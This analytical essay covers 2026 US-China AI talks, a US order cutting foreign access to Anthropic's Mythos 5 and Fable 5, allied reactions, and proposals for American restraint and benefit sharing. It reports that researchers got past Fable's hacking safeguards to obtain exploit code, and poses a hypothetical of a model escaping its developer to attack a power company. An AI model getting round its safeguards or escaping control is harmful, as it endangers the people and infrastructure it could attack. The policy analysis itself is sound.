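The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China's State Council called the exchange on risks constructive and said the Chinese side had argued for the United Nations as the main channel for global governance. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as with earlier climate talks, while the White House and the State Department wanted to manage specific security risks. In November 2024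 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the dialogue lapsed.

The US-China dialogue on AI revived when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. During the summit, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments also presented the rest of the summit differently. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine.

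Each side has claimed that the other wanted AI talks out of weakness. Bessent told CNBC that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he doubted there would be any talks if China were leading. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Chinese commentators argued that Trump wanted AI on the agenda because he feared China was gaining the advantage.

On that visit, from 23 to 25 September, the leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both countries would use the new term, but the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The governments also planned a memorandum on preventing and managing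 military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The incident channel reminded some people of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Huxiu, the hard question is who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and China wants neither side to set that threshold alone. If an American model escaped from its developer and attacked a Chinese power company, the United States would have to either stay silent or warn China, thereby admitting fault and revealing something about the model.

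In New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they would use the channel to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

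The governments had promised a session of the dialogue in November, and Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance it. Neither side seems to have announced a separate meeting of officials, so the session may have amounted to the AI portion of the 19 November talks between Trump and Xi. The next day Bessent presented an understanding on military AI as one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described it in three ways: that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. These commitments differ in scope, since an automatic system that shoots down incoming drones would break the first and broadest but comply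 with the other two.

The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. That could include weapons, but it commits China to nothing specific. According to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report drawing on Reuters, Trump told NBC News that some minimal limits on AI would be good and that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. The same day he told the assembled Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow regulation that stifled the technology.

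| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists | A dialogue between the two governments | Limits on what either government may build |
| Washington, September 2026 | A Super Intelligence Dialogue and an incident channel | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | Which incidents count, and who decides |
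| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must take part in major military operations | AI must always stay under human control | A joint definition, and any means of checking |

None of this covered chips. Huxiu reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had kept export controls off the September agenda, and Washington tightened them in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Neither side offered to limit the size of its models, open its laboratories to the other or give up its aim of leading. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

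A scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China thinks a sweeping framework for cooperation is "unrealistic" and recommends narrow projects such as comparing safety tests, agreeing on terms and rehearsing AI emergencies. She also warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The incident channel could help with that even if the two governments trust each other very little. It would not address the fear that one of them will gain a decisive advantage, because the leading country could report every accident faithfully and still gain one.

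### How far Mythos prompted the talks

Anthropic released Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software, shortly before the May summit, and Bessent discussed the two together. In DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, judged that Mythos at least partly drove the discussion of AI in the days before the summit. Chinese officials had first treated the model as American hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems remained exposed. In the same forum, Paul Triolo saw concern rising in both capitals and suggested that Washington consider letting China share in defensive uses.

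Both governments had reasons to talk before Mythos appeared, and they had met in Geneva two years earlier. In October 2025 a group of American and Chinese experts convened by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) agreed that AI poses systemic risks no country can deal with alone. Trump and Xi were also trying to preserve their trade truce, and a dialogue on AI was easy to announce. Mythos very likely explains why the May talks centred on cyberattacks and non-state groups, and it may have made Beijing more willing to take part, but it is a weaker explanation for what followed.

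Another scare may have helped prompt the incident channel. Huxiu recounts a CNN report of 18 September that an American military analyst had used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst rechecked the assessment and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the story to the talks. Bessent began pressing Chinese officials for the channel two days after CNN's report, but the two governments had been planning an AI dialogue since at least July.

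Lee also expected Beijing to keep building its own agents while negotiating rules for them. Chinese officials had concluded that a private American company could create a danger to their country and decide who received protection from it. Promises to report incidents or keep humans in charge of weapons would not give them the model.

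## The June 2026 cutoff of foreign access to Anthropic's models

America's allies did not get Mythos at first either. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine.

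Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven American partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Foreigners benefited somewhat, because Apple and Microsoft send their fixes to users everywhere, but a foreign bank or power company could not use the model to check its own software. Kerry (2026), a former acting US commerce secretary, reports in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that foreign diplomats complained that Anthropic had at first admitted only Americans.

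On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many competitors would have equally capable models within six to twelve months. The two months foreigners had waited were therefore a large part of their time to prepare.

### The order of 12 June

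On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to selected Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to the public with added safeguards that block dangerous requests about hacking. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test those safeguards.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from letting any foreign national use either model without a licence, inside or outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, but kept older models available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding.

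Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). His department acted after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

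Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models found the same flaws when its staff repeated the exercise, and that every model they tried could write the attack code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, the order did not deny Chinese intelligence anything described in the Amazon report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The government had a better argument about what might happen later. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a method that defeats a model's safeguards across the board, and the model behind Fable's safeguards was the same as Mythos 5.

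Officials may have had other motives. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved Fable's release before they stopped it. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, RAND Europe analyst Shamir (2026) thinks it plausible that the government wanted to block Fable for Americans too and used export controls as the nearest tool.

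Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the intention, since nothing suggests that officials were thinking about Europe at all. But a foreign hospital can still lose a service because of a dispute between Washington and a Californian company, and the hospital's government has no part in that dispute and cannot settle it.

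### Is a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company in private that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. The department cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, a power that an expert told Reuters it had never used before. It also cited a rule on exports to military intelligence users in listed countries. That was an odd choice, because Lutnick applied a rule about a few hostile states to every foreigner, including British officials who were helping to test the models.

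The order also depended on treating access to a model as an export. American law counts releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

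The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can distil a model, so access gradually gives the technology away. The essay counters with the example of ordinary software. A skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rule on foreigners in the United States does not cover that version. Alan Rozenshtein, writing for Lawfare, was more favorable to the government and called its legal framework "at least facially plausible".

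On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what standard he had used and whether he would apply it to other developers. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), also asked whether his department had consulted other agencies and the public, as the 2018 law requires for such controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A legal software company sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the main legal question remains open. A future commerce secretary could send another such letter, and allied governments would again learn of it when everyone else did.

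### How access came back

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick first eased the cutoff on 26 June, when he let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's also regained access. Anthropic describes the approved organisations as American, so a French engineer at one of them could use the model before the French government could.

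On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for official research. These promises gave the United States more influence over Anthropic, while its allies regained access without any guarantee that they would keep it.

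The European Union had to ask Washington for access to a company's product. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the users the order had cut off. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, three months after the first partners. The controls themselves had lasted eighteen days. During the wait for Mythos 5, the Commission could use a cybersecurity model from OpenAI, which was also subject to government reviews.

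### What allied governments said, and what they paid for

The European Commission's spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). She urged governments to quickly pass the Commission's plans for reducing dependence, but the Commission had published them on 3 June, nine days before the order.

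The European Commission's plans set a target of €422 billion over ten years for chips, data centres, AI and software, but the Commission had not worked out who would pay (Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would carry a strong preference for European suppliers. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and blamed American pressure for weakening it.

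France moved fastest. Four days after the order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that civil servants would get a tool built on models from Mistral, a Paris company and the EU's only large developer, and that the French firm ChapsVision would replace the American company Palantir at the domestic intelligence service. Palantir replied that its contract, renewed in late 2025, remained in force. Bergen and Nussbaum report both statements in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*. Four days is too short to choose software for a whole civil service, so the purchases must already have been in preparation, and the cutoff gave Lecornu a good time to announce them.

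Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, complained that the country treats every other threat to its sovereignty "with deadly seriousness" but not this one, according to Fierce Network's *U.S. Anthropic order throws a megaton of fuel on sovereign AI fire*. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* mentions reports that the order cut off the AI Security Institute and America's closest intelligence partners. Britain had a particular grievance because its scientists had helped make Fable safe to release and then lost access to it, much as British physicists had lost access to atomic research under the McMahon Act.

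Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models. Earlier in the year he had proposed that Canada, Britain and European countries join with Japan and South Korea to share computing power and bargain together. Japan, South Korea and Singapore appear in this debate mostly as partners whom others hoped to recruit. *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) reports that the cutoff also prompted warnings in India about foreign suppliers.

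Most of these governments had been paying for national AI well before June 2026:

| Government | Commitment | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | €20 billion plan for a few very large AI computing centres | February 2025 |
| Britain | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit | 2025 |
| Canada | C$2 billion for domestic computing power | 2024 |
| Japan | Plan for about one trillion yen over five years for domestic models | December 2025 |
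| South Korea | A state-backed contest to build a national model, and about ten trillion won for AI in the 2026 budget | August and December 2025 |
| India | About $1.25 billion for the IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 |
| Singapore | Over S$1 billion for public AI research until 2030 | January 2026 |

Kerry counts 46 countries that were putting public money into some 135 national AI projects in 2026. The order cannot have started programmes that were already running, but it may have enlarged them. Evidence for that would be budgets that grew faster than governments had planned, not speeches made in the following week. Satellite navigation is an awkward precedent for Europe, because ministers approved Galileo in 2002 and it started service fourteen years later.

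Private customers could react more quickly. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported a "huge" number of enquiries within days. Mistral was trying to raise money at nearly double its previous valuation, but Bloomberg had reported those talks before the order became public.

### Build, bargain or download

Politicians mostly concluded that their countries should build their own frontier models, but the cost makes this very hard. Shamir notes that Meta plans to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still trails OpenAI and Anthropic. If the EU raised all of its €422 billion, it would have about €42 billion a year for chips, data centres and software, roughly two fifths of Meta's planned spending. A country with its own model would still depend on the United States, because it would need Nvidia's chips, which Washington can also restrict. The United States and China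 control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the expense, and prefers smaller models that run in smaller data centres. Such models would work well enough in an office or a school but poorly in cybersecurity, where a defender with the second-best model may miss a flaw that an attacker with the best one finds.

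Shamir would rather make Europe too useful to cut off. American laboratories are short of computing power, and in May Anthropic agreed to buy some from xAI, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. He argues that a ban would hurt the Americans badly if Europe hosted many of their data centres. He adds that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all supply parts of the chip industry that American companies cannot do without. A reader replied under his article that the order bound a company wherever its machines stood, and also reached foreigners working inside American laboratories. Anthropic would therefore still have to obey Washington even if Europe hosted all its servers.

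The objection shows that hosting would not give Europe control, but it could still give an American president a reason to hesitate. The threat to withhold chipmaking tools is stronger in theory, but few governments would carry it out over an eighteen-day interruption, given how much they rely on American chips and protection. They might carry it out if the interruption were permanent.

Downloading an open-weight model is the cheapest protection, and nobody can switch the model off afterwards. Many of the best ones are Chinese, so a government that wants to escape American decisions may come to rely on Chinese companies for the next version. It can limit that risk by keeping the copy it has and switching to another developer later, as Singapore's programme did when it adopted Alibaba's Qwen. For most work, this looks like the best protection available to a middle-sized country. But open models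 trail closed ones by a few months, which is too long for defence against the newest cyberattacks, so for that a country still needs an arrangement with an American company that Washington will respect.

### The case for American priority

The Trump administration holds that American companies built these models and the United States should decide who uses them. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the White House values allies by how much they help it win the AI race. Trump told Axios that the Americans are "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was "losing their way entrepreneurially". On this view, countries that taxed, regulated or neglected their own industries have no claim to equal access to another country's models. There is also a security argument, since each additional user might steal the model or find a way around its safeguards, and the American government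 would have to deal with many of the consequences.

Allies have partly accepted this. In late June, while the controls on Anthropic's models were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing chip and mineral supplies. An executive at Cohere summarised their thinking as working with the American system where possible and building around it otherwise. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked only that trusted partners take part in the decisions.

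Kerry objects that the policy defeats the administration's aim, set out in its AI Action Plan, of getting the world to adopt American AI. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how the National Security Agency (NSA) collected foreigners' internet traffic. President Obama assured Americans that the programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. European customers looked for other suppliers, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. The parallel is good, but it also shows that such anger has limited effect, since Europe still relied on non-EU suppliers for 70 per cent of its cloud computing in 2026. The United States may be able to treat allies this way for years before it loses many of them as customers. It loses their trust sooner, which would matter most if it needed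 their help enforcing controls on China.

### The dispute over code-breaking research

By December the argument had moved from finished models to unpublished discoveries. The New York Times reported that the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The Financial Times traced the alarm to private findings at both companies suggesting that today's encryption might fail sooner than expected (both accounts are summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the agency's effort to "a secret regulatory regime". Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the agency has since denied slowing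 AI.

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had told the government about weaknesses that posed no immediate threat to the public, had restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause.

Banks and governments worldwide use the same few encryption methods as Americans do. If only the NSA and two companies know where those methods are weak, foreign governments cannot tell whether the secrecy is letting the NSA read their messages or protecting them until they can replace the methods. After Snowden, many will suspect that the NSA is reading their messages. They also cannot repair a weakness that nobody has described to them, whereas in June they at least knew which models they had lost.

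The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the Age of AI and Quantum Computing, We Need More Cryptography, Not Less* (2026), accepts that researchers should disclose such findings carefully, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The history of cryptography supports her. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, worked out a way for two people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and the agency kept it secret. Four years later, in 1977, when no machine could search for such ideas, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method, now known as RSA, and published it. Britain did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997.

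## Promises of restraint and sharing from a leading AI power

In June 2026 allied governments learned that they could lose an American AI model overnight. Rivals have more to fear, because the United States might one day use AI to overpower them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest ask what Washington could do beforehand to convince them that it would not. They use "trampling" to mean using AI to threaten another country's survival. Restraint means choosing not to trample anyone, even with the power to do so easily.

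The argument for American restraint rests on self-interest. A preventive war with a near-equal would probably do the United States great harm even if it won, so Americans benefit from making one less likely. Washington made similar choices at points in the Cold War, when it shaped its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

The promise is hard to believe for two reasons. The first is the commitment problem, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A promise made now has to bind a much stronger state later. A fine that hurts today may be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer, and foreign anger matters less to a country that no longer needs foreign help. The second is the type shift problem, in which intentions change. An election can bring in more aggressive leaders, and the same leaders may want more once domination is within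 reach. Nobody in government has ever held that much power, so an official's record of moderation is weak evidence of how he would use it.

### Why an aggressive state can fake most signals

A state can make a promise without giving anything up, so scholars of international relations look for signals that involve a sacrifice or the risk of one. Patell and Guest use four kinds of signal that the political scientist Kai Quek distinguishes.

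| Signal | When the state pays | Whether later conduct changes the cost | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public vow that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a base to protect an ally |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Maintaining that base for years |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit that a third party returns for good behaviour |

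Invented numbers make their mathematical model easier to follow. Suppose each side would lose 10 points in a preventive war. Domination would be worth 50 points to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and the rival would lose 100. The rival cannot tell which kind of leader it faces and will attack unless it sees a convincing signal of restraint.

A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of at most 10, because that is what it would lose in a war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the same loss of 10 and then gain 50 from domination. The aggressive leader would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would, and the rival would learn nothing from the signal. Installment costs have the same flaw, and a dominant state could probably also stop bearing them.

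Tying hands works differently, because the leader loses reputation only if it breaks its promise. If that loss is 20, an aggressive leader makes the promise, avoids the war, breaks the promise and still comes out 30 ahead. If the loss is 60, breaking the promise would leave the aggressive leader 10 worse off, so it keeps the promise. The rival then no longer needs to know whether the leader is aggressive.

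A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments punish broken promises in their later dealings, but a dominant state may not care.

A deposit works like a vow, because a country that breaks its promise loses something, but the loss doesn't depend on anyone's indignation. If the United States would forfeit 60 by trampling a rival, even an aggressive president would hold back. The power shift problem still applies, because a deposit worth 60 to the United States today might be worth only 5 once it is vastly richer.

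A vow can also expose an aggressive leader in one special case. A leader might fear that a rival will soon overtake it unless it uses its advantage. It could then prefer war now to binding itself, and its refusal to make the vow would reveal this.

Patell and Guest also account for changing intentions. With these numbers, the rival does better to attack if it sees more than a one in ten chance that a restrained leader will turn aggressive and dominate it, because a one in ten chance of losing 100 is as bad as a certain loss of 10. They conclude that a change of leadership can undo a vow that would otherwise have worked. But their own model implies that the vow is more durable than that, because a penalty of 60 also stops an aggressive leader. A new president would break the vow only if he valued domination at more than 60. Changing intentions mainly weaken signals that reveal a leader's character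 without changing what the leader gains or loses.

### Giving up the ability to dominate

A foreclosure guarantee, which removes the ability to break a promise, avoids these calculations. The United States gave one when it bought GPS satellites that could not degrade the civilian signal. For AI, Patell and Guest consider building systems that lack the abilities needed for domination, or that refuse to use them no matter who gives the order. Dangerous abilities tend to appear as a by-product of general ones, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Refusals are unreliable because users keep finding ways around them. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also easily undo its training to refuse, so a rival would need proof that nobody had altered the model since the last inspection.

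A rival would have to verify that the systems it knows about are harmless and that no others exist. Proving that no others exist may be harder, because inspectors would have to track large numbers of chips across the United States to rule out a secret data centre. American companies and agencies would also want to hide how their models work, partly to avoid teaching the rival to build better ones.

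A harmless model could still cause harm through what it invents or helps to build. An AI that speeds up general research might help to design a weapon, which an army could then use without the AI. Blocking all such research would give up much of the benefit of AI. A harmless model might also help to build a successor that isn't harmless, so the guarantee would have to carry over to each new generation. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. A method that did work could also make a badly chosen rule permanent.

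### What Washington could do now

The near-term measures in *Demonstrating Restraint* are more modest. Regular diplomacy gives adversaries some evidence of American aims, updates that evidence as officials change, and lets Washington find out whether they believe it. It can also draw attention to uses of AI that help everyone, such as eradicating diseases.

Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The United States already accepts this principle in the UN Charter. Officials could get around such a clause, but requiring the government to follow a public process to remove it would give other countries some warning. Limits built into chips could stop anyone from training models with particular abilities, though the technology may take several years to develop.

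Patell and Guest also suggest changing how the United States decides to use force. Presidents have ordered limited strikes without asking Congress, reporting them within 48 hours. A 2014 bill would have required presidents to consult Congress before significant conflicts, but it covered only combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. It might not have covered a sudden strike by machines. Congress could close these gaps and require fuller reports on secret weapons programmes that use AI. But announcing rules for weapons that nobody has seen might persuade rivals that those weapons are coming.

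Three further ideas are speculative. The US government could buy weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. It could rig its own key systems to lock if it struck first, much as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed UN sanctions to return automatically. Or it could place something valuable in escrow with a third party and forfeit it if it broke its promise.

Computer chips suit escrow well because they can stay abroad indefinitely while Americans use them over the internet. A deposit that the United States gets back on a fixed date protects a rival only until then. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington attacked a rival. American forces might try to recover them first, but they would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. The host would need to be independent enough to act against the United States and trusted enough to hold its chips, and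 few countries are both.

### When partial reassurance is enough

None of these measures would calm a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and meant to use it. Patell and Guest argue that real governments are much less certain. Rival governments may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it against them. They may also expect to catch up eventually, so a promise would only have to hold until then.

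Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would then use it against them. The combined risk is 15 per cent, above the 10 per cent at which the rival in the earlier example attacks. Measures that lowered the chance of Washington using its advantage to 30 per cent would cut the combined risk to 7.5 per cent, and the rival would wait. If the war could turn nuclear, the rival would expect more damage from it and would accept a higher risk of the advantage being used against them before attacking.

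This argument is convincing for now, while most Chinese experts do not see a decisive moment approaching. It gets weaker as AI improves, because a breakthrough would make the rival think it more likely that a decisive advantage is possible and that the United States would have it, but restraint can lower only the perceived chance of abuse. If the rival became sure of both, Washington would have to convince it that the chance of abuse was below 10 per cent instead of below 40. The United States would therefore do better to start on measures that take time, such as verification and chip limits, before anyone urgently needs them.

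### What a leader could share

Sharing gives other countries something to gain from the leader's power, in addition to the protection that restraint offers. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) also makes a moral case for sharing, arguing that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. It contrasts a family of barber-surgeons in London, who kept obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations, with Volvo, which let every carmaker use its 1959 three-point seat belt for free. The paper treats the right to help govern a technology as a separate question, but France and the European Commission cared more about that right than about material benefits when they dealt with American missiles and GPS.

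The proposals for AI differ in whether they offer benefits or control. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible benefits into money, access to models, and the computing power, data and skills needed to build them. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes sharing ownership and some control. Aschenbrenner, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, would offer benefits to rivals that had already lost the race. The American government promotes sales of American chips and models to friendly countries.

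| Proposal | What the leader shares | With whom | What stops it from withdrawing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payments (Dennis and colleagues) | Part of AI profits or tax revenue | Mainly poorer countries | A binding contract signed early, or shares that recipients already own |
| Access (Dennis and colleagues) | Use of models, or computing power | Mainly poorer countries | Nothing for online services, though nobody can recall a downloaded model |
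| Joint project (Forethought) | Ownership, votes and some physical control | Founding members, investors and states that stop frontier training | Kill switches, divided model weights and control of chip supplies |
| Aschenbrenner's offer | Peaceful uses of superintelligence and a promise not to interfere | China and other adversaries | Nothing |
| American exports | Chips, models and software | Friendly countries | Lost sales and goodwill |

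Money is the simplest thing to share, but governments have a poor record of giving it. In 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7 per cent of national income for foreign aid. One proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away a share of any enormous future profits. OpenAI's original cap on investors' returns resembled this, but by the time of their report the company was reportedly planning to drop it. A fund that held shares in AI companies on behalf of other countries would be harder to cancel than such a promise.

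Cheap access helps less than it seems. Moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month in early 2025, equal to 9 per cent of average monthly income in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices were falling fast, but a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection. Computing power can also be shared over the internet, but the provider can adjust or withdraw it at any time. Dennis and colleagues list this control as an advantage, but it benefits the provider. A country that plans around the service and then loses it may be worse off than if it had never been offered. A leading state could also use sharing to apply pressure, for example by restricting a technology that markets would have spread anyway and then demanding concessions for lifting the restriction.

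European governments face the same risk from American sales. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that its companies trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. They warn that Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and decline. Buying more American AI would ease the decline but make Europe more dependent.

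### An Intelsat for AGI

Two papers from 2023 proposed joint AI development. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggested a collaborative that would give states a legitimate way to obtain advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposed a treaty organisation that would share the benefits of its research among its members but screen researchers to keep sensitive work under control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, notes that shared benefits may attract states not at the forefront of AI. But a state close behind the leader has more to give up by joining.

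Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that AGI will serve mainly commercial purposes, which makes the satellite consortium a better model than the Manhattan Project. The group's 2026 proposal gives tentative details. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join the United States as founding members. The United States would own 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive 10 per cent. Other countries and companies could buy the rest, but only governments could vote.

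Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Comsat began with a larger share of Intelsat than the United States would have under this proposal, but still needed partners to pass a budget.

The physical safeguards matter more than the votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders. These measures address the power shift problem better than a vow because they would still work if Washington stopped caring about its reputation.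 They are weaker for the data centres on American soil, where soldiers could disable a switch and encryption would not help if a usable copy of the model were already running.

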